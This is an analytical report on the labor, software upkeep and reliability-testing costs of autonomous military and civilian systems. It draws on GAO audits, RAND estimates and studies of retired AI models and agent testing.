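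Whether the analysts are a hidden cost of the drone depends on what the Air Force would have done without it. If a crewed aircraft had collected the same video and signals, someone would have had to study them too, so most of the analysts cancel out in a comparison at equal output. Without the analysis centers, the Guardian's count falls from 212 people to 117. Without its imagery analysts, the Global Hawk's falls from 260 to about 100. A fair comparison with a crewed aircraft would start from those lower numbers and count the crewed aircraft's own mechanics and commanders.

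However, some of the analysis is not extra work, because large crewed surveillance aircraft also carry people who study the sensor data during the flight. On a drone, that work has to move to the ground. A buyer can't leave out the analysts, because without them a commander has only hours of raw pictures. Major Richard Johnson, the Air Force spokesman who supplied the 260 figure, said that turning Global Hawk's data into usable intelligence takes a lot of manpower.

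The order of events suggests that the Air Force needed most of the analysts because it chose to collect more imagery. It could have kept watching one spot at a time, with a few people studying the picture, and received the service it had originally wanted. Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone were skeptical that the extra imagery was worth the money, because the aim is to find a target with as few resources as possible, not to see everything.

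Staffing these aircraft had a large effect on the budget. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in 2017, enough to fill about 44 continuous patrols. At 170 people per patrol, that would require roughly 7,500 people. The true number of patrols was lower because some of those hours went on training and transit.

The autonomy paradox therefore holds for the drone force as a whole, but these counts don't show whether it holds per hour of surveillance. Testing that would also require a count of the people a crewed aircraft needs to do the same job.

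Watling makes a similar argument about ground forces. He considers adding a small armed robot and a surveillance drone to an infantry squad of 12 soldiers in three teams. Two of the teams have to stay as they are, because the robot can't assault a trench, climb into a building or handle prisoners. The third team gains firepower, but one soldier must stay with the robot, another must fly the drone, and neither soldier should be alone on a battlefield. The squad therefore still needs all 12 soldiers, although it is more lethal.

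This is expert judgment based on trials and visits to Ukraine, and Watling gives no before-and-after headcount. It is also in some tension with the drone evidence, because if a squad of the same size can do more, an army could in principle get the same effect from fewer squads and so save labor. Watling answers that each task needs a minimum number of people, and that an enemy with its own drones creates a need for air defense and electronic warfare specialists. But an army that refused to buy robots would need those specialists too, so that need doesn't result from automation.

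### Smaller crews on the same ships

The US Navy came closer to a direct test, because it cut crews on ships it already had. Its "optimal manning" initiative began in 2001 and aimed to save personnel costs by making work more efficient. In 2003, GAO's *Military Personnel* recommended that the Navy set goals for crew size and adopt labor-saving technology to keep down the total cost of owning ships.

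GAO found that between fiscal years 2001 and 2009 the Navy cut its requirement for enlisted sailors on cruisers and destroyers by about 20 percent, and actual crews shrank by about 16 percent. In 2010 the Navy concluded that this policy had harmed the readiness of its ships and began to restore the crews.

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) covers the costs through fiscal year 2015. Personnel costs fell for most ship classes and stayed lower even after the Navy had partly restored the crews. But maintenance costs rose enough to offset the savings, total operating and support costs increased, and the repair backlog grew.

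A small crew could well cause this increase. Sailors do much of the routine upkeep on a ship, and jobs they have no time for can turn into bigger repairs later. Navy officials blamed smaller crews for part of the increase, but they also blamed longer deployments and other factors, and GAO's analysis did not separate these effects. Maintenance costs also kept rising for most ship classes after the initiative ended. That might be because upkeep missed earlier led to later repairs, or because something other than crew size was driving the costs.

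In 2022, GAO wrote that the Navy had tried to reduce crews through automation, and that maintenance costs rose sharply when the automated systems failed to work as intended. This is a stronger claim than the published findings of the 2017 study support. GAO cited that study and a 2021 report on fatigue and crew shortages.

Not all of the cuts came from automation. The Navy had also changed the standards it used to convert a ship's workload into a number of sailors. GAO found in 2017 that the Navy's standard workweek might overstate the time sailors had for productive work, and that the Navy's rules did not require it to measure work done in port. After the Navy revised its method, the required crew rose by 32 people, or about 10 percent, on Arleigh Burke destroyers and by 23, or about 6 percent, on LPD-17 amphibious transport ships. By the Navy's own later figures, part of the earlier labor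 saving was work it had not counted. GAO told Congress in 2017 that the Navy had cut crews without supporting analysis, and that the cuts contributed to overwork and safety risks.

The Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, to run with a core crew of only 40, and relied on contractors and shore staff for much of the maintenance. It later raised the core crew to 50. John Pendleton of GAO said in a podcast that crews tend to grow as the Navy gets to know a new ship. In 2014 GAO reported that each ship's yearly cost was close to that of larger ships with bigger crews, such as frigates, and might exceed it. The small crew was not the only cause, because the ships also had new and unreliable machinery.

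### Uncrewed vessels and the missing estimate

An uncrewed vessel has no sailors to fix a pump at sea. However, it can be cheaper to buy because the designer can leave out bunks, galleys and everything else a crew needs, as the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) explains.

In December 2020 the Navy planned to spend $4.3 billion over five years on 21 uncrewed vessels and submersibles. GAO's *Uncrewed Maritime Systems* (2022) criticizes the plan for omitting the large costs of operating and sustaining the vessels and of the "digital infrastructure" (such as control software, data stores and simulators) that would let them work without a crew. A senior official expected the infrastructure alone to cost billions, but the Navy had budgeted $293 million for it. The Navy also had not worked out how many sailors it would need to operate the vessels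 from shore or from other ships.

The Navy said the technology was too immature for it to model the running costs. That is a reasonable basis for giving a wide range, but not for leaving the costs out. GAO pointed out that the Navy often gives estimates for crewed ships that are also at an early stage. If operating and support made up only half of the lifecycle cost, which is less than the average for crewed weapon systems, the omitted costs would be as large as the whole $4.3 billion.

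The Navy agreed to produce estimates, but as of September 2024 it did not plan to finish them until the programs entered formal acquisition, which GAO said might be several years away. GAO still wanted rough estimates immediately. In January 2025 the Congressional Budget Office wrote that the future number of these vessels and their costs "have not yet been determined", according to The Hill.

Since then the Navy has changed its plans repeatedly. In 2025 it merged its large and medium vessel programs into one, and late that year it put about 200 robotics projects from 25 program offices under a single executive, according to The Maritime Executive's *GAO*. Putting the projects under one executive responded to a finding that GAO first made in a classified report and later published in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). Under the old arrangement, uncrewed systems competed with ships and submarines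 for money, and leaders kept changing. In March 2026 the Navy replaced the merged program with a "marketplace", in which companies develop vessels largely at their own expense and the Navy buys those that pass sea trials.

In September 2026 the Navy announced orders for 30 medium vessels, ten from each of three companies (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships*). *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (Ceder, 2026) gives a price of around $40 million each, or about $1.2 billion in all. The 2020 plan averaged about $205 million per vehicle, although it included larger vessels and submersibles.

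If that price holds, the buyer benefits, but the missing support costs will probably be a larger share of the total. Immaturity is also a weaker reason for not publishing a full estimate now that the Navy is ordering vessels by the dozen.

Some development costs are also easy to overlook. The Navy received four earlier test vessels from another Pentagon office, which had spent about $370 million on the vessels, their control software and related technology. The Navy's program manager said in 2022 that the Navy was getting the vessels "free of charge", although taxpayers had already paid for them through the other office's budget.

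Rebecca Gassler, who runs the new robotics portfolio, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who directs surface warfare, told a Senate subcommittee that the Navy needs personnel, training and infrastructure to use unmanned surface vessels in large numbers (Gassler and Trinque, 2026, *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*). They said the vessels would go through the same cycle of maintenance, training, certification and deployment as the rest of the fleet.

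The Navy is already assigning people to its uncrewed vessels. It increased its small uncrewed vessels from four to hundreds during 2025 and created a career path for officers who specialize in them, according to Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026). It has also set up squadrons to operate and maintain the boats. The first two junior officers finished a twelve-month tour in one of these squadrons in March 2026, according to Davidson's *First SWO U Officers set to bring unmanned expertise to the Fleet* (2026).

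The testimony also raises the possibility that contractors will operate some vessels, and in some cases own them. This might be cheaper, since a company can move staff between customers. But a fall in the number of sailors per vessel would then be weak evidence that fewer people are needed, unless the count included contractors.

Uncrewed vessels could also add to the costs of the ships around them. In the summer of 2026, the Seahawk, one of the Navy's two 135-foot test vessels, became the first medium uncrewed vessel to join a carrier strike group, according to Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026). Before it sailed, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that such vessels might need refueling more often than the rest of the group, which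 would mean more visits from tankers. The crews and fuel for those visits would then be part of the uncrewed vessel's cost, even if the Navy's accounts list them elsewhere.

Whether the Navy will need fewer sailors depends on whether it buys fewer crewed ships. Gassler and Trinque say the uncrewed vessels will add to the crewed fleet, and that a new frigate will take the missions that need people on board. The Navy is seeking 122 ships and 63 unmanned platforms over five years, according to *U.S. Navy Unveils $65.8 Billion Shipbuilding Push to Launch Trump's 'Golden Fleet'* (Schuler, 2026). If it would have bought the same 122 ships anyway, it will need more people to support the uncrewed vessels, as the Air Force did with its drones.

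### One operator and many vehicles

The best answer to the autonomy paradox is that one operator can supervise several vehicles if they can run without help most of the time. Watling thinks that two people could oversee the firing of a platoon of robotic antitank weapons, but that the platoon would still need more people to repair the vehicles, tow them out of soft ground and stand watch while others sleep.

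Sharing operators between aircraft would only slightly reduce the staff of the drone patrol in the Guardian's graphic. Mission control has 20 pilots and sensor operators per patrol. If each crew handled four aircraft, a patrol would need only five of these people, and its total staff would fall from 212 to 197, or 7 percent. A drone that flew itself perfectly would need none of the 20, but the patrol would still need 192 people, a reduction of 9 percent. The saving in money could be greater, since pilots are expensive to train. But automating half the work of the 42 video and signals staff would cut 21 people, slightly more than removing every pilot and sensor operator from mission control.

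Sharing supervisors helps more when supervision is most of the labor. Suppose each vehicle in a fleet needs a person's help 10 percent of the time, at random moments. One supervisor could serve ten vehicles on average, but requests sometimes coincide, so the fleet needs extra supervisors. The table shows how many supervisors must be on duty for requests to outnumber them no more than about 5 percent of the time. The inputs are invented, and the results come from the binomial distribution.

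| Vehicles in the fleet | Supervisors on duty | Vehicles per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 15 | 6.7 |

A larger fleet needs fewer supervisors per vehicle because demand for help is steadier across many vehicles, which is why companies with many driverless taxis can share remote staff among them. Estimates of eventual labor cost based on small trials may therefore be too high. However, a round-the-clock service needs at least four employees for each supervisor on duty, so keeping 15 supervisors on duty requires at least 60 on the payroll.

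The calculation also assumes that vehicles need help independently of each other. A storm, a faulty software update or enemy jamming could affect the whole fleet at once. With 20 vehicles and four supervisors, 16 vehicles would then have to wait. Waiting does little harm if a vehicle can stop safely, but it could be disastrous for one under attack. Military planners therefore have to employ more supervisors than the average hour requires or accept losing some vehicles.

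No public count from 2025 or 2026 seems to give the number of sailors or operators per vehicle in regular service, though one would settle much of this question. The Navy now has hundreds of small vessels, so such a count should be possible. To be useful, it would have to include mechanics and planners as well as the person at the controls. Commander Matthew Martinez, who took charge of a new drone-boat squadron in San Diego, named all three groups as essential, according to the U.S. Navy.

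Headcounts also don't measure the danger to the people counted. In the Guardian's graphic, 149 of the 212 people work in mission control or analysis, which can be thousands of miles from the aircraft, and the 63 near the runway stay on the ground, so nobody is on board to die if the drone crashes. An armed force might sensibly pay for a larger staff to avoid crew deaths, but its accounts should still include the extra pay.

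How much an uncrewed system improves safety depends on where its operators have to be. In June 2022 Watling traveled with a Ukrainian unit that wanted to fly an autonomous camera drone over Russian positions. To do so, eight people had to drive into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and hold their position for several hours.

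## What does it cost to keep the software working?

The Guardian's staff list for a drone patrol includes 77 maintainers but no programmers. Teams of government employees and contractors elsewhere have to maintain the drones' software.

Software costs money to maintain every year, even though it doesn't wear out, because the things around it change. A supplier stops making a processor, and the replacement needs different code. Someone finds a security flaw that was there from the start. A map service or radio link the program relies on switches to a new format.

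In a 2019 audit of weapon software, GAO noted that a technician can replace a broken tread on a tracked vehicle, but sustaining software typically means writing, testing and deploying new code. One weapon may contain hundreds or even thousands of software systems that have to keep working together.

The Pentagon recognizes four kinds of software sustainment. Corrective work fixes errors, adaptive work adjusts the software to new surroundings, preventive work makes it more reliable, and perfective work improves what it can do. An Army project to move some software to Windows 10 fit all four. Counting improvements as sustainment makes costs harder to compare. For example, an upgrade that lets a driverless truck work in snow would raise its software costs but also improve the truck.

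Office systems give a rough idea of the scale. US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and GAO reports that about 80 percent typically goes to operating and maintaining existing systems. For 21 Defense Department business systems, the share was 70 percent of $9.1 billion over three years, according to MeriTalk. Both figures include the cost of running the systems, so software upkeep alone is a smaller share.

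### From a fault to an installed fix

A fix has to go through several steps before it helps anyone, and different things make each step expensive.

| Step | The work | What raises the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Notice the fault and record the details | Faults that produce no error message |
| Diagnosis | Reproduce the fault and find its cause | Poor records, or no access to the code |
| Change | Write new code or retrain a model | The size of the change |
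| Testing | Check the fix and whatever it might have broken | The harm that an error could do |
| Release | Approve the new version and tell users | The number of approvals |
| Installation | Load it onto every machine | Many machines, or machines with no network connection |
| Follow-up | Confirm that the machines have it and that it works | Scattered owners |

Diagnosis, coding and testing cost about the same for 20 machines as for 2,000, so the cost per machine is lower in a large fleet. In the invented truck example, a $400,000 software contract covered 20 trucks and added $10 to the cost of each hour of work. If the same contract covered 200 trucks, it would add $1, and the net saving would rise from $5 an hour to $14. This favors a company with thousands of identical robotaxis over an armed force with a few dozen drones of one type.

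Diagnosis and coding also depend on who is allowed to see the code. GAO found that the Pentagon often buys a license to a weapon's software while the contractor keeps ownership of the source code. A limited license costs less at first, but the Pentagon needs complete technical data if it wants other companies to compete for later upgrades. Officials said they sometimes don't know which rights they need until years after a weapon enters service. One official suggested setting a price in the original contract for extra rights that the government could buy later if it needed them.

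### The Army's remotely operated weapon station

Installation was the difficult part for the Army's Common Remotely Operated Weapons Station, a gun mount whose estimated operating and support cost rose 335 percent between 2017 and 2022.

GAO doesn't list software among the causes of the increase. It says the Army had more stations than before, planned to keep them longer, had changed how it calculated maintenance costs, and was spending too much on parts for the main frame and the thermal camera. The Defense Department treats the number of stations and their planned life as sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase comes from having more stations.

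The cost estimate for the Navy Multiband Terminal, a satellite communications terminal, rose 365 percent between 2015 and 2022, partly because the Navy was upgrading its software about every two years. A longer service life and obsolete parts also raised the estimate.

Soldiers have to release the weapon station's travel locks before they switch it on, and forgetting can damage the housing. According to GAO, part of the Army's fix was a software update that applies a gentle turning force at startup and warns the operator if it meets resistance. The Army estimated that installing the update on every station would save up to $7.7 million a year.

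The Army planned to release the update in February 2023 and expected units to install it within 90 days. It released the update in August 2024 and gave units 120 days to install it. Units had reported installing it on about 37 percent of stations by May 2025, and on fewer than half by July. As of December 2025, the Defense Department had not given GAO a newer figure.

Army officials gave several reasons for the slow installation:

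- The data system that tracks such instructions doesn't send reminders.
- There may not have been enough people to install the software, or enough money to ship the discs it came on.
- The National Guard, the Reserve and equipment stores use their stations less, so they may have put the update off.
- The officials who issued the instruction had no authority to enforce it.
- Program officials didn't know which headquarters office should receive progress reports, and no headquarters had asked for any.

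Until GAO inquired, the Army was not monitoring whether units installed the update. GAO recommended that the Army make sure they do, and the Defense Department agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in spring 2026.

On the original schedule, every station would have had the update by about May 2023. Over the 26 months to July 2025, the delay cost the Army at most about $17 million, minus whatever the updated stations had saved. More than half the stations still lacked the update, and GAO estimates that updating them would save more than $130 million over their remaining 30 years or so, or about $4.3 million a year. Both totals rely on the Army's "up to" estimate and assume that soldiers pay attention to the warning.

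GAO doesn't explain the 18 months before the release, so programming or testing may have caused some of that delay. The software was finished by August 2024, so faster programming would not have helped after that. A robotaxi company that owns its cars and updates them over a network avoids most of these problems. Armed forces often can't, because they keep some equipment in storage and some off networks for security.

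### What the Pentagon's records leave out

In 2019 the Pentagon expected to spend at least $15 billion on software sustainment over five years, but GAO found that its records were too incomplete to show the full cost. The Army's database of operating and support costs had room for software costs but contained none. Navy staff collected software costs for shipboard systems by hand, so they concentrated on the most expensive and most numerous systems. The Pentagon's cost office told the government's own software centers in January 2017 to report their costs, but it had received nothing from them by September 2018.

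The Pentagon also reports to Congress on the maintenance work it wants government depots to be able to do, but the software part of those reports had a large gap.

| Estimated cost of core software work, $ millions | Air Force | Army | Navy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 393 | 33 | 3 | 429 |
| 2014 | 451 | 75 | 7 | 533 |
| 2016 | 605 | 75 | 77 | 757 |
| 2018 | 596 | 232 | 0 | 828 |

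The Navy was still maintaining software in 2018 but reported no spending on it because it didn't consider the work depot maintenance. Even so, the reported total nearly doubled in six years. Some of that growth, especially the Army's jump in 2018, may come from better counting. The reported amounts also cover only part of the work, since the $15 billion forecast averages $3 billion a year.

The records have improved since then. GAO has closed all five of its 2019 recommendations as implemented. The Navy included software in the December 2022 report, and by September 2024 the department-wide cost database covered software maintenance too. The database can divide a software project's cost among weapons based on the number in service. That is a sensible way to handle shared software, but if crewed and uncrewed vehicles used the same program and the uncrewed ones needed most of the programmers'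 time, the accounts might not show it.

Public budgets don't give a total for software. The Department of Defense's *Defense Operations and Maintenance Overview* (2025) divides about $48 billion of depot maintenance for fiscal year 2026 by type of equipment, with no line for software. The Air Force and Space Force have requested $24.8 billion for weapon sustainment in fiscal year 2027. Military Times (2026) lists software updates among the uses of that money but doesn't give a separate amount for them.

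The budget overview cites software as one reason for higher spending on the crewed F-22 and F-35 fighters. Because modern crewed aircraft also need a lot of software upkeep, a comparison should count only the cost of maintaining the extra software that replaces the crew. No publicly available figure isolates that cost, and early forecasts can miss it entirely, as the Army's did when it left out contractors' software work on the Gray Eagle drone.

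### Models that go out of date

Many autonomous systems rely on learned models, which need a kind of upkeep that ordinary software doesn't. A learned model gets its behavior from examples rather than from explicit instructions written by programmers. If the world stops resembling those examples, the model becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed the code, a problem engineers call drift. For example, a driverless car trained before electric scooters became common might misjudge how fast one is approaching.

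Correcting drift means collecting and labeling new examples, retraining the model and testing it again. Someone has to notice the drift first, which can be difficult because a drifted model still gives an answer and produces no error message. The owner therefore has to keep paying people to check samples of the model's output, even in years when they find nothing wrong.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described why learned systems are hard to maintain in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). Technical debt is the extra work that programmers leave for later when they take a shortcut now. The paper listed several ways in which machine learning adds to it:

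- A model combines all its inputs, so altering one changes how it uses the others. The authors called this "changing anything changes everything".
- One team's model may use the output of another team's model as an input. An improvement to the second model can then make the first one worse.
- Other programs may start using a model's output without its owners knowing, and break when the owners change it.
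- A model can influence the data that it later learns from, as when a system that chooses advertisements learns from clicks on the ones it chose.
- Most of the code in a mature system may only move data in and out of the model. The authors suggested that this could be 95 percent of it.

Sculley and colleagues drew on experience and did not measure these costs. They were also writing when companies using machine learning mostly trained their own models. Many now rent a general-purpose model from a provider, which saves them the work of training it, but the provider can withdraw it.

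### When a provider retires a model

A program that uses a rented model sends its requests to the provider's computers, so those requests fail once the provider shuts the model down. The customer can't keep an old copy, as it could with ordinary software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a case study of a commercial question-answering system, reports that these shutdowns have been happening roughly every 12 months. Each time, the company has to find a replacement model for every affected product. The replacement must maintain answer quality, respond quickly enough in each region and not cost much more.

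In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, a site where people publish code, for changes that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The search found 3,933 apparent changes involving models that had already shut down. Many were false matches, so two people checked a sample by hand, and Kim used their results to correct the estimates. About 82 percent of the real replacements came after the shutdown date.

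Of the late replacements the checkers confirmed, 40 percent repaired something in use and 45 percent mentioned no breakage. Only 27 percent of late fixes came within a month of the shutdown.

Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice for its models, and programmers made 89 percent of the replacements late. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, only 13 percent were late. Notice may not explain the whole difference, because leaving the OpenAI service meant rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. For another OpenAI model, programmers made 97 percent of the replacements late despite six months' notice.

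The size of the change depended on how the program used the model.

| How the program uses the model | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| AI agent or other use of tools | 5 | 63 |
| Looks up documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Model trained further on the customer's own examples | 14 | 693 |

The agent figure may be too low. In the smaller sample that people checked by hand, the medians for the last three types ranged from 224 to 411 lines. Even so, a few hundred lines is perhaps a few days' work for a programmer, and less with AI help. Customers who had trained a model further on their own examples have more work to do, because that training doesn't carry over to the replacement.

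For high-stakes work, the main expense is probably checking that the new model does the job as well as the old one. Few of the projects seem to have done much checking. Only 4.5 percent of the descriptions mentioned a set of tests, and 11 percent of the changes added a line of testing or evaluation code. About 8 percent of the confirmed replacements involved a silent failure, in which the program kept running without reporting the error, as when a program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

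These were public projects, and many were probably hobbies, so companies with paying customers may do better. But Kim found that popular projects were no earlier than obscure ones, and that projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

If the Army's weapon station relied on a rented model, the Army would have to replace the model about 30 times over the station's remaining 30 years, at the rate models are now retired, and test each replacement. A buyer can avoid this by running a model on its own computers, but it must then pay for the computers, the security updates and eventually a better model.

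### AI that finds flaws and AI that fixes them

AI raises upkeep costs by finding flaws that somebody has to deal with, and lowers them by making fixes cheaper to write.

By mid-November 2026, the year's count of recorded software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws, and that share has barely changed, so the number they exploit has also roughly doubled. Maintainers can leave many of the others for later, but they first have to work out which are urgent.

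Some maintainers have not kept up with the flaws reported to them. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4 percent were fixed, although that share should rise as maintainers work through the newer reports. A large company can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

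AI already helps write routine changes. In Kim's data, 43 percent of the changes credited an AI coding assistant. Most replacements still came late, which suggests that something other than writing the code held people up. They may not have known about the deadline, or may have had more pressing work.

So far, AI has sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair, at least in software whose maintainers have little time or money. No public study seems to have compared the hours or dollars spent on maintenance before and after AI came into use, so it's unclear whether AI has made upkeep more expensive overall. The flaws were also there before AI found them, and some of the money spent on fixing them now will prevent attacks later.

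Cheaper code will probably reduce maintenance costs more for websites than for vehicles and weapons. A website's owner can install a fix in minutes and undo it if it fails. The owner of a driverless truck or an armed drone has to test the fix more thoroughly and install it on every machine, and AI that writes code does much less to reduce those costs.

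## What does it cost to show that an autonomous system is reliable enough?

How much testing a driverless truck or an armed drone needs depends mostly on how often it is allowed to fail. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a machine fails once in ten attempts, but needs millions of attempts, nearly all uneventful, to find out whether it fails once in a million.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same chance p of failing on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

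(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. After 3,000 trials without a failure, that upper bound falls to about 0.1 percent. Each tenfold reduction in the bound takes ten times as many trials. One failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester then needs almost 60 percent more trials to make the same claim.

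The true failure rate may be far below the bound. But the rule holds only if the trials resemble the work the machine will later do, and if nobody changes the machine along the way.

### Miles and dollars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the 2013 rate). That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years.

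Even 275 million miles is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5 percent chance of passing the test by driving that far without a death. A more useful test, which a car 20 percent safer than human drivers would pass 80 percent of the time, takes 11.3 billion miles.

The test costs in the table are based on an invented figure of $3 a mile. Of that, $2.40 is for a safety driver, who costs $60 an hour and drives 25 miles in that time, and $0.60 is for the car and its support.

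| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show the car is no worse, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost | $825 million | $12 million | $5 million |
| Miles to show the car is 20% better | 11.3 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| Cost | $34 billion | $483 million | $195 million |

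Whether a buyer can afford the $825 million depends on the size of the fleet. If the cost is spread over 1,000 of the hypothetical trucks from earlier, each working 20,000 hours, it comes to $41 an hour. That is most of the $50 an hour in driver's wages that the truck was supposed to save. With 100,000 trucks, the cost falls to 41 cents an hour.

The required mileage also depends on the standard. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes an estimate by the engineer Philip Koopman that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths. Showing that a car matches them would take 600 million miles without a death. But Kalra and Paddock note that society might accept a car that is at most slightly worse than a human driver. If "slightly" means 20 percent, and the car is really 20 percent better, their formula gives 2.8 billion miles instead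 of 11.3 billion.

Proving that an autonomous car is safer than human drivers costs much less when the car is much safer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an engineering paper, criticizes RAND, the supplier Mobileye and the carmaker Volvo for using a bell curve that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The error matters little for a 20 percent improvement, where the test would involve about 100 deaths. For an 80 percent improvement, the RAND formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a test with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, or $1.7 billion at $3 a mile, which is a twentieth of the cost of proving a 20 percent improvement.

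### Software that must almost never fail

Aircraft controls have to meet a much higher reliability standard than cars. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10 billion hours before failing. Running 10,000 copies at once, it would take 114 years to accumulate that many hours. By the rule of three, the copies would have to run without a failure for three times as long to provide convincing evidence of that reliability.

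Fixing each fault as it is found and projecting the improvement forward can still leave an impractically long test. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Each successive fault takes longer to find because it causes failures less often than the one before.

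The two NASA researchers also doubted the common remedy of having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the result that most versions produce. This approach works well only if the versions fail independently, and nobody can confirm that by experiment at such low failure rates. A company that uses one AI model to check another faces the same problem.

They found an exception. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. Flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so this doesn't help with them, but it could help with an AI agent that processes a few insurance claims an hour, provided that someone can check its answers as fast as it produces them.

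### What an update does to earlier evidence

After a software update, the earlier test miles were driven by a program that is no longer in use. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 10 million of them since its last update. On the strictest view, only those 10 million count, and the upper bound on the fleet's death rate rises from 1.09 to 30 per 100 million miles.

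That view is usually too harsh, because an update to the passenger's screen, for example, probably doesn't change the braking code. Engineers also rerun old test cases on the new version, which is called regression testing. This catches old faults that have come back and new ones that affect a recorded situation, but it can miss a new fault in a situation that nobody recorded.

Checking on the road whether an update has added a deadly fault is expensive. If the fault might kill one person every 10 million miles, ruling it out takes 30 million miles without a death, which costs $90 million at $3 a mile. A company that tested a new update this way every month would spend more than $1 billion a year.

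Software updates sometimes break systems. The US missile defense system THAAD failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Steckler, 2026).

The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires further tests when a design changes after its first operational trials. Repeating every test would make frequent updates unaffordable, so someone has to judge which earlier results still apply. Kalra and Paddock recommend that regulators plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in.

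### Testing in the armed forces

Testing accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons, according to RAND figures that Steckler quotes. These shares are for whole classes of weapon, so they don't show how much autonomy adds to the cost of testing. Steckler expects autonomous systems to cost more to test, because officials have to trust them near civilians and friendly troops without a person guiding them.

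The MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, shows how long the process can last. The Navy awarded a $262 million contract in 2012 to meet an urgent request, and the aircraft flew a year later. It could not begin operations until 2019, after six years of development and assessment. Five years later, the Navy decided to get rid of it. The six years included both testing and fixing the aircraft, and Steckler doesn't separate the two.

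Skipping tests can leave weaknesses undiscovered until a system is in use. The Pentagon's Replicator program fielded Switchblade attack drones quickly, but limited early testing left them unprepared for the jamming they met in Ukraine. Operational tests can reveal such weaknesses, as they did when they showed how little continuous coverage the Global Hawk could supply. In May 2025 the Pentagon nevertheless cut the staff of its test office by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent.

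Ukraine has shortened testing and approval further. The process took one to two years for an unmanned system before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Ukraine has better reason to move quickly, because the drones are cheap and, as a soldier told Steckler, if one goes wrong, "we simply stop using it."

The statistics support this approach for disposable drones. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit could confirm an improvement that large in a couple of dozen flights. Those flights would provide almost no information about how often the drone might attack the wrong people, because such attacks are much rarer and measuring their rate takes a much longer test.

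### Why AI agents cost more to test than chatbots

An AI agent completes a task in many steps, so each trial takes longer and uses more computing than a single question to a chatbot. Errors also build up. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never recovers from a mistake, finishes a 50-step task correctly about 60 percent of the time.

The steps also occur in situations with few examples. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) examined a multinational company's log of 251,734 purchasing cases and nearly 1.6 million events. The log had only 42 kinds of action, but the right next step could also depend on the item, the amount of money and whether a person or a computer had acted. Including these details divided the events into 668 different situations.

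About one in eight decisions then involved a combination of situation and action that appeared fewer than 1,000 times. By the rule of three, even 1,000 cases without an error can't rule out an error rate of 0.3 percent. A company with more than a million records can therefore still know little about how an agent would handle an unusual invoice.

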